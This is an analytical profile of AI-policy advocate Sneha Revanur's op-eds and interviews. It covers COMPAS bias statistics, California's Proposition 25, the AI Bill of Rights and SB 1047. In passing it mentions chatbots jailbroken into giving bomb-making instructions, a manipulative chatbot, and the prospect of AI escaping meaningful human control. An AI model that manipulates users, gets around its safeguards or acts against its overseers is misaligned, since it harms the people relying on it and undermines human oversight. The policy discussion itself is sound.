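# Sneha Revanur's op-eds and interviews on AI risk, regulation and youth advocacy

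## Who is Sneha Revanur, and what did she argue first?

Sneha Revanur is an American campaigner on AI policy. In the summer of 2020, when she was 15 and living in San Jose, California, she founded Encode Justice, a group of high school and college students now called Encode. Her first subject was the software that courts use to help decide who waits for trial in jail. Since 2023 she has also warned about very large-scale AI disasters. She was the youngest person on *Time*'s 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Politico called her the closest thing the movement to rein in AI had to the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

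She has said that Encode began with 20 or 30 students, many from her school or neighboring ones. Press reports from 2023 put its membership at 600, then 800, then about 900, in 30 countries. Its main funder that year was the Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The Hindu also lists several foundations and individual donors.

Her arguments are spread across short texts. She has signed few op-eds, and both in the table below have a co-author. She wrote one with Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. She wrote the other with the actor Jason George, and Encode posted it on its website. She also signed an open letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which appears in CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The other texts are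 interviews with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, Politico, the *Washington Post*, *Time* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The interviews need a little more care as evidence because a journalist chose the questions and an editor cut the answers.

| Date | Outlet | Form | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Thomson Reuters Foundation | Interview | Young people have the most to lose from unjust algorithms and have no movement to match those on climate and guns |
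| July 19, 2022 | The Hill | Op-ed with Marc Rotenberg | The White House should take up its stalled AI Bill of Rights again |
| October 2022 | CAIDP | Open letter, one of many signatories | Delay harms people whom opaque systems already judge |
| 2023 | Politico | Interview | Policymakers are out of touch with the technology, and generative AI now needs attention too |
| 2023 | *Washington Post* | Interview | Lived experience of technology is a credential |
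| September 2023 | *Time* | Interview | The slow response to social media is a warning for AI |
| Late 2023 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Interview | AI needs enforceable rules, for present harms and for possible catastrophes |
| September 2024 | Encode's website | Op-ed with Jason George | Governor Newsom should sign SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |

### The ProPublica investigation

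Revanur traces her interest in AI to a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS, a risk assessment algorithm that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Courts across the country were using such scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In the *Bulletin* interview, she calls the findings "a rude awakening" because she had thought algorithms were objective and neutral.

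ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if the police arrested and booked that person for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher, which the software labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. It could compare prediction and outcome for 7,214 people. The last row here follows from ProPublica's counts.

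| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the whole group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

Revanur correctly says that the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend, referring to the false positive rates in the first row. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias and answered, in effect, that the third row is the right measure of fairness. It considered a score fair if Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. COMPAS scores roughly met that standard in ProPublica's own data.

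A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A, it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. The other 500 people in the group's false positive calculation are those who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In group B, it flags 300 people, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, so the rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A.

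In general,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who do, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If p differs between two groups and PPV does not, at least one of the two error rates has to differ as well, short of perfect prediction. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica had found is a direct consequence of this. In a later version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova also confirmed that COMPAS was approximately well calibrated, which means that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica took the point and reported it, in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores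 Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

That does not clear COMPAS. Chouldechova added that even a score without predictive bias can do unequal harm if people with high scores get stricter penalties, and that is more or less how the scores are meant to be used. ProPublica also based p on arrests, not crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests accurately will carry that bias along. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes this objection to pretrial tools in general. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that a data processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The last two rows of the table are therefore probably too high, but the error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, which Revanur's argument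 rests on.

So the ProPublica study supports a narrower claim than the "staggering" racial bias she describes. Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated high risk, and using a mathematical formula did not prevent this. A better formula would not remove the disparity, and neither would a human judge whose hunches were equally reliable for both groups. Whether to use such a score depends a good deal on what it replaces, which in California was cash bail.

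### Proposition 25

Under cash bail, people awaiting trial can go home if they can pay. California passed a law in 2018, SB 10, to end the practice and have courts rely on risk assessments to decide whom to release. The bail companies faced ruin in the state and spent $11 million fighting the law, according to Local News Matters' *California voters help big business override lawmakers* (2020). They gathered signatures for a referendum, which put the law on hold until voters could decide in November 2020, through Proposition 25, whether it should take effect.

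Revanur, too, thought cash bail was unjust, but she objected to the replacement, which she saw as a tool much like COMPAS for nearly every pretrial case in the state. She thought few voters understood the danger. She rallied other students, who phoned voters, made explanatory material and worked with community organizations.

Her summary, that an algorithm would have replaced bail, simplifies the law. Judges would have consulted the algorithm's score before deciding, as Local News Matters explained after the vote. The coalition that Encode joined was at least as worried about the judges as about the algorithm. Its statement, Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020), calls the tools racially biased. It also warns that judges could jail people before trial in nearly all felony cases, with no bail and hardly any due process, and that probation departments would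 get large sums to supervise people who were released.

Voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes (56.4%) to 7,232,380 (43.6%), according to the California Secretary of State's official count. In Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, 52.6% voted to keep it.

Revanur overstates her group's role when she says that she and her peers "were eventually able to defeat the measure". Campaign filings with the California Secretary of State show $10.2 million in contributions against Proposition 25 by mid-October, including $9.8 million through a committee sponsored by a bail trade association. A single bail business, Triton Management Services, had given $2.7 million by September, according to the Rose Institute's *Proposition 25*, which also lists a police officers' association, the district attorneys and sheriffs of most counties, and the NAACP as opponents. Given the scale of this opposition,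 a group of a few dozen students can hardly have decided a vote with a margin of 2.1 million.

Still, money alone does not explain the result, because the law's supporters had raised more, $13.4 million by the same date. A real grassroots campaign opposed the measure alongside the bail industry's, as Human Rights Watch's *Californians Vote Criminal Legal System Reform* (2020) insists, and so did the Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. Local News Matters reported that supporters blamed the loss on the split among civil rights advocates, the measure's place at the bottom of the ballot, its confusing wording and a year of controversy over the algorithms. Encode contributed to that controversy, along with much larger organizations.

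It is also hard to say how much the win achieved. Cash bail stayed, and so did the algorithms, which EFF pointed out were already in use in 49 of California's 58 counties. California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25's Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* had predicted that under the new law more people would go free before arraignment, their first appearance in court. That is awkward for a campaign against unjust detention, though it does not fully answer the coalition's fear about what judges would do later in the process. A voter who cared mainly about keeping people out of jail had reasons to vote either way.

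### The op-ed in The Hill and the AI Bill of Rights

After the vote, Encode moved on to facial recognition, surveillance in schools and privacy bills. By 2022, Revanur was arguing for something broader, a federal statement of what people are owed when an automated system is used to judge them.

The idea came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its director, Eric Lander, and deputy director, Alondra Nelson, proposed it in a 2021 *Wired* article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. They wanted people to have the right to know when AI influences a decision about their civil rights, freedom from pervasive surveillance and from AI that nobody has carefully audited, and some recourse when an algorithm harms them. To enforce these rights, they suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them, require its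 contractors to comply, or pass new laws. OSTP held six listening sessions and invited public comments. Nelson said the text would come out in May 2022, but it was not released that month.

Rotenberg and Revanur's op-ed, "Time to act now on AI Bill of Rights", appeared in The Hill on July 19, 2022, while the Senate was considering Arati Prabhakar as the next director of OSTP. Revanur later told the *Bulletin* that they had called on the nominee to make the project a priority again. The open letter they both signed that fall gives reasons at more length. The signatories told Prabhakar that the delay was harming Americans who face "opaque determinations" every day in housing, employment, credit and education. This argument extends the complaint about COMPAS from defendants to everyone. They also argued that without a legislative agenda or a clear statement of principles, neither allies nor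 adversaries could tell what the United States wanted from AI policy.

The White House published the text on October 4, eleven weeks after the op-ed, when CAIDP was still gathering signatures for the letter. Revanur credits the summer's advocacy, which included contacting senators, with getting the project moving. The end of a leadership change at the office that had been working on the text for a year would explain the timing equally well. There is better evidence that Encode influenced the thinking behind the text. Nelson told the *Washington Post* that Encode's members had brought the issues "to life", for instance by describing facial recognition cameras in their school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused them.

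The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, people's data should be protected, people should get notice and an explanation when a system affects them, and they should be able to turn to a human instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the document, said in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that it uses the term "automated systems" instead of "AI" because what counts as AI keeps changing. The wording suits Revanur's first cause, because a risk score can be a fairly simple formula.

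The Blueprint had no legal force. Revanur called it "a great starting point" in the *Bulletin* but said that its principles were not enforceable and that the country needed "regulations with real teeth". Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* likewise describes a nonbinding roadmap, and a job applicant rejected by a faulty program could not have sued under the Blueprint. Federal agencies did begin related work, in areas that Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* says included hiring, credit, health care and tenant screening. Law enforcement was one of the notable absences, so the follow-up was weakest close to the subject Revanur had started with.

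Others tried to give the Blueprint more force. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, pressed agencies to finish what they had promised alongside it. Senator Ed Markey and more than a dozen other Democrats asked President Biden to make the Blueprint official federal policy by executive order, Common Dreams reported. Biden's October 2023 order on AI cited the Blueprint, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Blueprint is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, and Congress did not write the Blueprint's principles into a general AI law while Biden was in office.

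## What dangers does she see in AI, and how did her view change?

Until 2022, Revanur mainly warned that institutions would trust software that did not deserve it. She described this earlier view in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk and similar subjects. In 2020, she said, she expected society to delegate more and more authority to AI, as courts were doing with risk scores. She thought the main risk was that the AI "wouldn't be good enough" and that people would overestimate it and defer to it for the sake of efficiency. Now she fears the opposite mistake, that society is "greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities".

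### From over-trust to underestimation

Her recollection slightly simplifies the record. The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021) reported that June that Encode was starting to work on software that watches students during tests and on systems that profile students as likely to be violent. A program that wrongly marks a student as violent fits her account because it is unreliable. Surveillance fits less well, because a camera that recognizes every face in a school hallway threatens privacy more than one that gets half of them wrong. Encode was therefore already objecting to some systems for what they could do when they worked.

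Her view changed in 2023, when she told Politico that Encode was pivoting to include generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, an interview with her college newspaper, shows her partway through the change. By then, Encode had also begun to address social media and job losses. She had helped draft an open letter on AI risks with nine other youth organizations, and she spoke of a "growing tension" between present-day and longer-term risks. By the end of the year she was talking about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control.

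She has given two accounts of what changed her mind. In the Politico interview, she pointed to a news story about a manipulative chatbot. In 2026 she credited ChatGPT, which came out in her freshman year of college. Using such models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. Friends who knew about her advocacy had already tried to reason with her about the larger risks with little success, and she says no specific argument persuaded her.

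Both accounts can be true, but they support different beliefs. Even a fairly weak chatbot can manipulate its users, and if it does, its developer does not fully control how it behaves. Daily use of ChatGPT undercut the assumption she now says was behind her dismissal, that AI would not become very capable. It counts in favor of the 2023 account that it is closer to the events, and in favor of the 2026 account that it is more self-critical. However, she gave the 2026 account on a podcast whose listeners are mostly already convinced about catastrophic risk.

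Neither experience fully supports her fear of catastrophe. She learned from ChatGPT that AI was better than she had thought, and she is open about having extrapolated the rest. She says that to avoid being "blindsided again", she had to switch to a way of thinking that tolerates an uncomfortable amount of extrapolation and imagination. There is a decent case for that, since anyone who followed machine learning trends in 2020 would have predicted the next few years better than she did. But a general willingness to extrapolate is no guide to which disasters to expect, so each of her specific warnings still needs its own evidence.

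### The examples in the Bulletin interview

In late 2023, Revanur told the *Bulletin* in Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* that new risks of catastrophic harm had become apparent over the past year. As evidence, she said that people had "jailbroken" ChatGPT to produce bomb-making instructions and that an AI for drug discovery had designed "tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons in just hours".

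The drug-discovery example goes back to a 2022 study by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses machine learning to look for medicines. In the follow-up article *AI in drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) discuss how a generative algorithm, a program that proposes new molecules, could come up with a known nerve agent and tens of thousands of related compounds. The study was done entirely on a computer and produced a list of candidate molecules that software predicted to be toxic. It did not show that anyone could make them or turn them into a weapon, or that they would be as toxic as predicted. In slides for a chemical security seminar, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals (2024) describes the search for new molecules as a cycle of designing, making and testing, and the study covered only the designing.

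Revanur had the scale right, but "lethal chemical weapons" is wrong. The study is still worrying because it showed how easily people could use a tool for finding medicines to find poisons instead. But it is an odd example of what was new in 2023, because the program was specialized for chemistry and the study came out before ChatGPT. A law that covered only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might not have applied to the program.

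The chatbot example is weaker. Jailbreaking a chatbot means wording a request so that the chatbot gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The jailbreak shows that the safeguards could be bypassed. How dangerous it was depends on whether the instructions were correct and how much more a person could do with them than with a search engine and a library. The interview doesn't include that comparison.

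Revanur then said that systems were "slipping out of our control", and later that people could lose "meaningful human control" of AI, with consequences that might be "unrecoverable". Neither example supports this, because both involve people misusing AI. The chatbot's developer failed to control what users got out of it, but the users got what they asked for, and the researchers at the drug company were in control throughout. Loss of control would mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, and in 2023 she gave no example of that.

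### Is the divide between ethics and safety illusory?

In the same interview she said that Encode wanted to prepare for these threats without losing sight of the harms people already faced. That put her between two camps, and many people in each thought the other was a distraction or worse. Researchers and activists in "AI ethics" study injustices that existing systems cause, like the unequal error rates of COMPAS. Those in "AI safety" mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems could do, including causing human extinction. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized, it’s worse than that* (2023) described belief in an existential threat as one of at least three extreme positions competing for attention that June. Another was Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker's view that the AI boom continued Big Tech's long assault on digital and other rights.

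Revanur came from the ethics side, but in October 2023 her organization, Encode Justice, worked with the Future of Life Institute, a prominent group on the safety side. That March, the institute had called for AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The two organizations' letter to eight members of Congress, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), gives the chatbot and drug-discovery examples in nearly the words Revanur used in the *Bulletin*, but introduces them more cautiously with "early reports indicate". It mainly argues that lawmakers should reject the "false choice" between addressing documented harms and possible catastrophes, because regulating AI is "not zero-sum".

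The letter proposes requiring developers to get a federal license for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Developers could release an advanced system only after demonstrating that it was fair, safe and reliable and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The same agency would probably regulate both risk scores for defendants and frontier models.

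In February 2024 Revanur appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024). The episode summary lists "the illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety" among her topics, and the discussion of it lasts almost ten minutes. She also spoke about the importance of humans in the loop, meaning that a person checks or approves what a system does, and of AIs identifying themselves as AIs.

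These two safeguards are good candidates for common ground. A human reviewer might catch a biased score or stop an AI system from doing something dangerous. People who know they are dealing with a machine are harder to deceive, whether the deceiver wants their money or their vote. Both safeguards resemble principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

However, keeping a human in the loop protects people less than it seems to. In her first campaign, Revanur opposed Proposition 25 even though it would have left judges the final say. She believed that people defer too readily to a poor system, and if so, they are unlikely to watch a much better one more closely. Disclosure is also limited, because users learn what they are talking to but not whether its answers are true or its behavior is safe.

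Her critics argued that attention is scarce. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, made this case most clearly in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). He granted that policymakers could in theory address both present harms and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in virtually every domain. But he argued that in practice, limited time, resources and political capital force them to choose.

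O'Shaughnessy gave two examples from that year. The White House had negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers, but these applied only to future models more powerful than any then available. The companies largely escaped responsibility for the products they were already selling, while many of them were laying off their responsible AI teams. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress, he proposed licenses for systems more capable than existing ones and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also feared that talk of superintelligence would move decisions into national security forums, where civil rights groups are not represented, and would make costly policies look reasonable, such as requiring a license to train an advanced model, which would be hard on small businesses and open-source developers.

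O'Shaughnessy published this six weeks before the joint letter, which answers part of his argument. The letter's licensing plan covers systems already in use, and the letter calls for tests of bias and discrimination and says industry should not dominate the conversation. Progress also has not stalled for lack of data, money or new ideas, as he thought it might. But his argument about attention does not depend on a stall, and "not zero-sum" is more an assertion than a reply to it. Even if one law covers both kinds of harm, an agency would still have to decide which to investigate with the staff it has.

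Revanur's later remarks support O'Shaughnessy on this point. She told 80,000 Hours that governments respond to crises and often focus too much on the kind they have just had. After Mythos, a powerful AI model, was announced, officials concentrated on cyberattacks and neglected preparations against biological ones. If attention to one catastrophic risk can lead officials to neglect another, it can presumably lead them to neglect discrimination in hiring too. She also said that Encode looks for political candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and have ambitious plans on job loss and children's safety, and that this combination has been "hard to find so far".

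Others who want to bridge the two camps claim somewhat less than she does. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the split a false binary but also sets out where the two sides differ. In a TIME profile, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone sees many common solutions, such as oversight and closer scrutiny of technology companies, but admits that there are sometimes trade-offs. That seems more accurate than calling the divide "illusory". The camps can often support the same bill but will still disagree about priorities when they can't have everything.

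The disagreement has become more about how much attention long-term risks deserve. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the group takes these risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets when existing models already need urgent regulation. AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. Karanam reports that the researchers surveyed were far more engaged with near- and medium-term effects on society than with existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI in the future.

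### Biological attack and presidential power

By 2026 Revanur's own concerns had moved well toward the safety side. She singled out biological attack, which she said she is "extremely concerned about". She said a disruptive cyberattack might do just enough damage to alert people to the danger, while a bad biological weapon could be much harder to recover from. She thinks nobody is attempting easy improvements to biological preparedness because the subject does not feel pressing. She did not say in the interview how much AI adds to the danger, so this is a judgment about severity more than likelihood.

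Some experts share the concern in a general way. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel put weapons among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. It also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. These figures are opinions, and they don't help much with choosing among the risks because so many were rated this high, but they do show that her fear is not eccentric.

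Her other large worry is who will control powerful AI. The winner of the 2028 presidential election, she says, could be in charge during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Even if progress is slower, that president will make momentous decisions about AI. She expects the executive branch to be the first to understand how powerful the technology is and to leave Congress and the courts "in the dark". She thinks this could get substantially worse as models become more important to national security. As a remedy, she is excited about getting the other two branches to adopt AI faster.

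This proposal is surprising from someone who entered politics to keep an algorithm out of California's courts. It follows from her change of mind, since a judge who has never used a capable model will probably underestimate it, as she did. She could also argue that using AI for legal research differs from consulting a risk score before jailing someone. But she did not specify which uses she has in mind, and her old worry about judges deferring to software applies to a legal memo as well as to a risk score.

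The remedy may also be inadequate. Using commercial AI will help legislators understand the technology, but it will not show them what an agency is doing with a model that outsiders cannot use, and Revanur says in the same interview that the most capable models are not available to the public. To check the executive, Congress and the courts would also need information about those models and the authority to act on it.

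### Soldiers and scouts

Revanur partly blames her habits as an advocate for her failure to see what she now considers the main danger. She told 80,000 Hours that politics rewards persuasion. Advocates learn to hold coalitions together and find the message that moves each audience, and they can master a message without ever asking whether it is true. She calls this being a "soldier", whereas a "scout" tries to find out what is true. She admires people in AI safety for being good scouts, who even question an offhand remark as if it were a serious claim. But she adds that careful thinking alone does not make anything happen. She believes an advocate needs both habits, though getting good at one tends to erode the other.

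Revanur became an advocate very young, and says she took catastrophic risk seriously only when she asked herself whether she was fundamentally wrong. That doesn't quite match what she says earlier in the interview, that her friends' arguments didn't persuade her but using ChatGPT did. Perhaps using it led her to question her views. If so, her case is not very encouraging about how well advocates can correct their errors by reasoning alone.

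She advises other advocates to build up their knowledge, occasionally ask what they might be getting wrong, and spend time with smart people who value "unmotivated disagreement". She suggests looking for such people at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers where a newcomer can question an expert over lunch. The researchers there may well be good at disagreeing, but most of them already accept the view she came round to, so they are less likely to find its mistakes than someone like O'Shaughnessy, who doesn't share it.

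## Why does she want laws before a disaster, and what should they require?

Revanur came to believe in 2023 that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. If it could, waiting for one before passing laws makes little sense. She told the newsletter The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, that politicians should not need a disaster to take AI seriously. Her fullest argument for early laws is the op-ed she wrote in September 2024 with Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who had helped negotiate the AI terms in the actors' union's contract. They asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.

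Encode's news page lists the piece as "Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety" and doesn't name a newspaper or magazine that ran it. Encode also co-sponsored the bill, which the op-ed doesn't mention. In California, an outside group that co-sponsors a bill can take part in negotiating its details.

### The case for acting early

In the text that Encode posted, Revanur and George begin with social media, which people once expected to connect everyone and topple autocrats. By the time its effects on elections and mental health were clear, they write, the platforms were entrenched and it was "too late". Revanur had drawn the same lesson in *Time* the year before.

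The comparison with social media shows the harm of delay better than it shows what an early law should contain. Legislators who shared the optimism of 2004 would hardly have known what to forbid. For AI, Revanur and George have to show that the dangers are easier to foresee, and they cite researchers' warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those dangers are very different from the harms of social media. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a chatbot company could have harmed teenagers' mental health for years without violating it. Revanur and George concede that the bill "isn't a panacea".

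The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a fairer statement of the problem in a later bill analysis: acting on limited evidence may produce measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly jump. The social media story illustrates only the risk of waiting.

Their next argument is about consent. They write that a handful of companies are raising the risk of major harm to everyone and asking the public to trust them to manage it "on our behalf and by themselves". If the risk is real, this is a good reason to regulate, because the companies take the profits while other people would bear much of the possible damage. A vote in the legislature is about as close as a society can get to giving or refusing consent, and SB 1047 won an average of two-thirds of each chamber, according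 to a Guardian article that Encode reposted. Groups sympathetic to the bill ran or commissioned the polls that found large majorities for it. But when one sympathetic pollster worked with an opponent to test the arguments against the bill, 62% of Californians still supported it.

To show that the danger was close, Revanur and George point out that OpenAI had just rated a new system, o1, "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous one. The op-ed reports the "medium" rating correctly but leaves out OpenAI's reason, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but those experts already knew a lot, and OpenAI said non-experts could not use it to create one.

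OpenAI's risk ratings were low, medium, high and critical. According to its system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI rated o1 "medium", the highest rating that still allowed a release. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this rating required no special action, whereas a "high" rating would have delayed the release until extra safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test of whether the model could help novices. The US and UK safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before release, but OpenAI's report does not include their results.

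OpenAI was grading its own product on incomplete evidence, and a higher grade would have delayed the launch. That is a better argument for SB 1047 than the "medium" rating, which is now out of date. OpenAI also gave "medium" to o3-mini, a later model, but in July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biological and chemical risk. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

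I find the op-ed's point about broken symmetry between promises and duties its most persuasive one.

At events convened by the White House and in Seoul, developers had already committed to much of the testing that the bill required, but many resisted being held accountable for it. If the promises were practical, it is hard to see why a law requiring the same testing would ruin anyone. Opponents replied that a company can revise a voluntary policy that works badly, while a prosecutor looking back after a disaster may judge harshly what counted as reasonable. But the public can't rely on a promise that the company is free to revise.

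The phrase "these companies" is too broad, though. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the bill's backers incorporated its feedback, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *SB 1047*. Revanur and George themselves quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissing other companies' threats to leave California as "theater".

They also compare AI to cars. Manufacturers tested electric vehicles extensively because the batteries can explode, and selling a very fast car without seatbelts would be irresponsible, so they ask, "why should we treat AI developers differently?"

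Cars are a mixed precedent. American manufacturers sold them for decades before federal law required seatbelts in the late 1960s, another case where regulation came after many deaths. Today the government writes the safety standards and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. SB 1047 would have been less strict in that respect, because each AI developer would have written its own safety protocol.

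AI is also harder to test than a car. Engineers can crash a car into a wall and measure what happens to the dummy. Someone testing a chatbot for weapons risk has to guess what the most skillful malicious user could get out of it, and users may later find abilities that the testers missed. This weakens the claim that the bill's requirements were simply common sense, but it isn't an argument against testing. Carmakers can learn from crashes and recall a faulty model, but nobody wants to learn from a biological attack that a chatbot was dangerous.

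### What SB 1047 would have required

Revanur and George summarize the bill as testing, safeguards, accountability and transparency. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) matches their summary, but they leave out some of the bill's more intrusive parts.

At first, the bill would have covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. A small start-up would therefore have been very unlikely to fall under the bill by accident.

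"Critical harm" meant one of these, if the model caused it or materially helped someone cause it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
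- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion addresses the weakness in Revanur's example of the jailbroken chatbot, where it was unclear whether the bomb-making instructions contained anything a person couldn't find in a library.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. The op-ed does not mention the audits, the ban on release, or the shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch".

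A newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology policy group, misdescribed that requirement as a duty to shut down an unsafe model before training began. Before starting training, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. This meant stopping the training, the model and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that misreadings of the text caused some of the disagreement over the bill and influenced its final amendments.

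The bill's liability provision, which covered legal responsibility for harm, was also narrower than the word "liability" suggests. The state's attorney general could sue, but a developer's basic duty was to take reasonable care, so it could defend itself by showing that its tests and safeguards were adequate. Strict liability would have made it pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the bill "wasn't even really proposing strict liability", and the op-ed accurately describes the provision as accountability for companies that cause harm by failing to take precautions.

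### Newsom's veto and the other objections

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He supported its aims, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes, but objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he warned that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation.

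One of Revanur's favorite examples supports him, because SB 1047 would have done nothing about the drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules. But that is more a reason to pass a second law than to reject the first, and a bill that covered small models would have burdened many more companies.

Newsom also complained, in a statement quoted in Morrison & Foerster's *Social Links*, that the bill ignored whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Judging AI systems by their use makes sense for the problem Revanur started with, because a formula that ranks people matters much more in a courtroom than in a video game. But it works badly for weapons, since a model that can help someone plan an attack is dangerous even as an ordinary consumer chatbot.

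Supporters thought Newsom exaggerated the burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That is true of much of the bill, but its duty of reasonable care and ban on unreasonably risky releases went further, so a company could have followed a bad policy and still broken the law.

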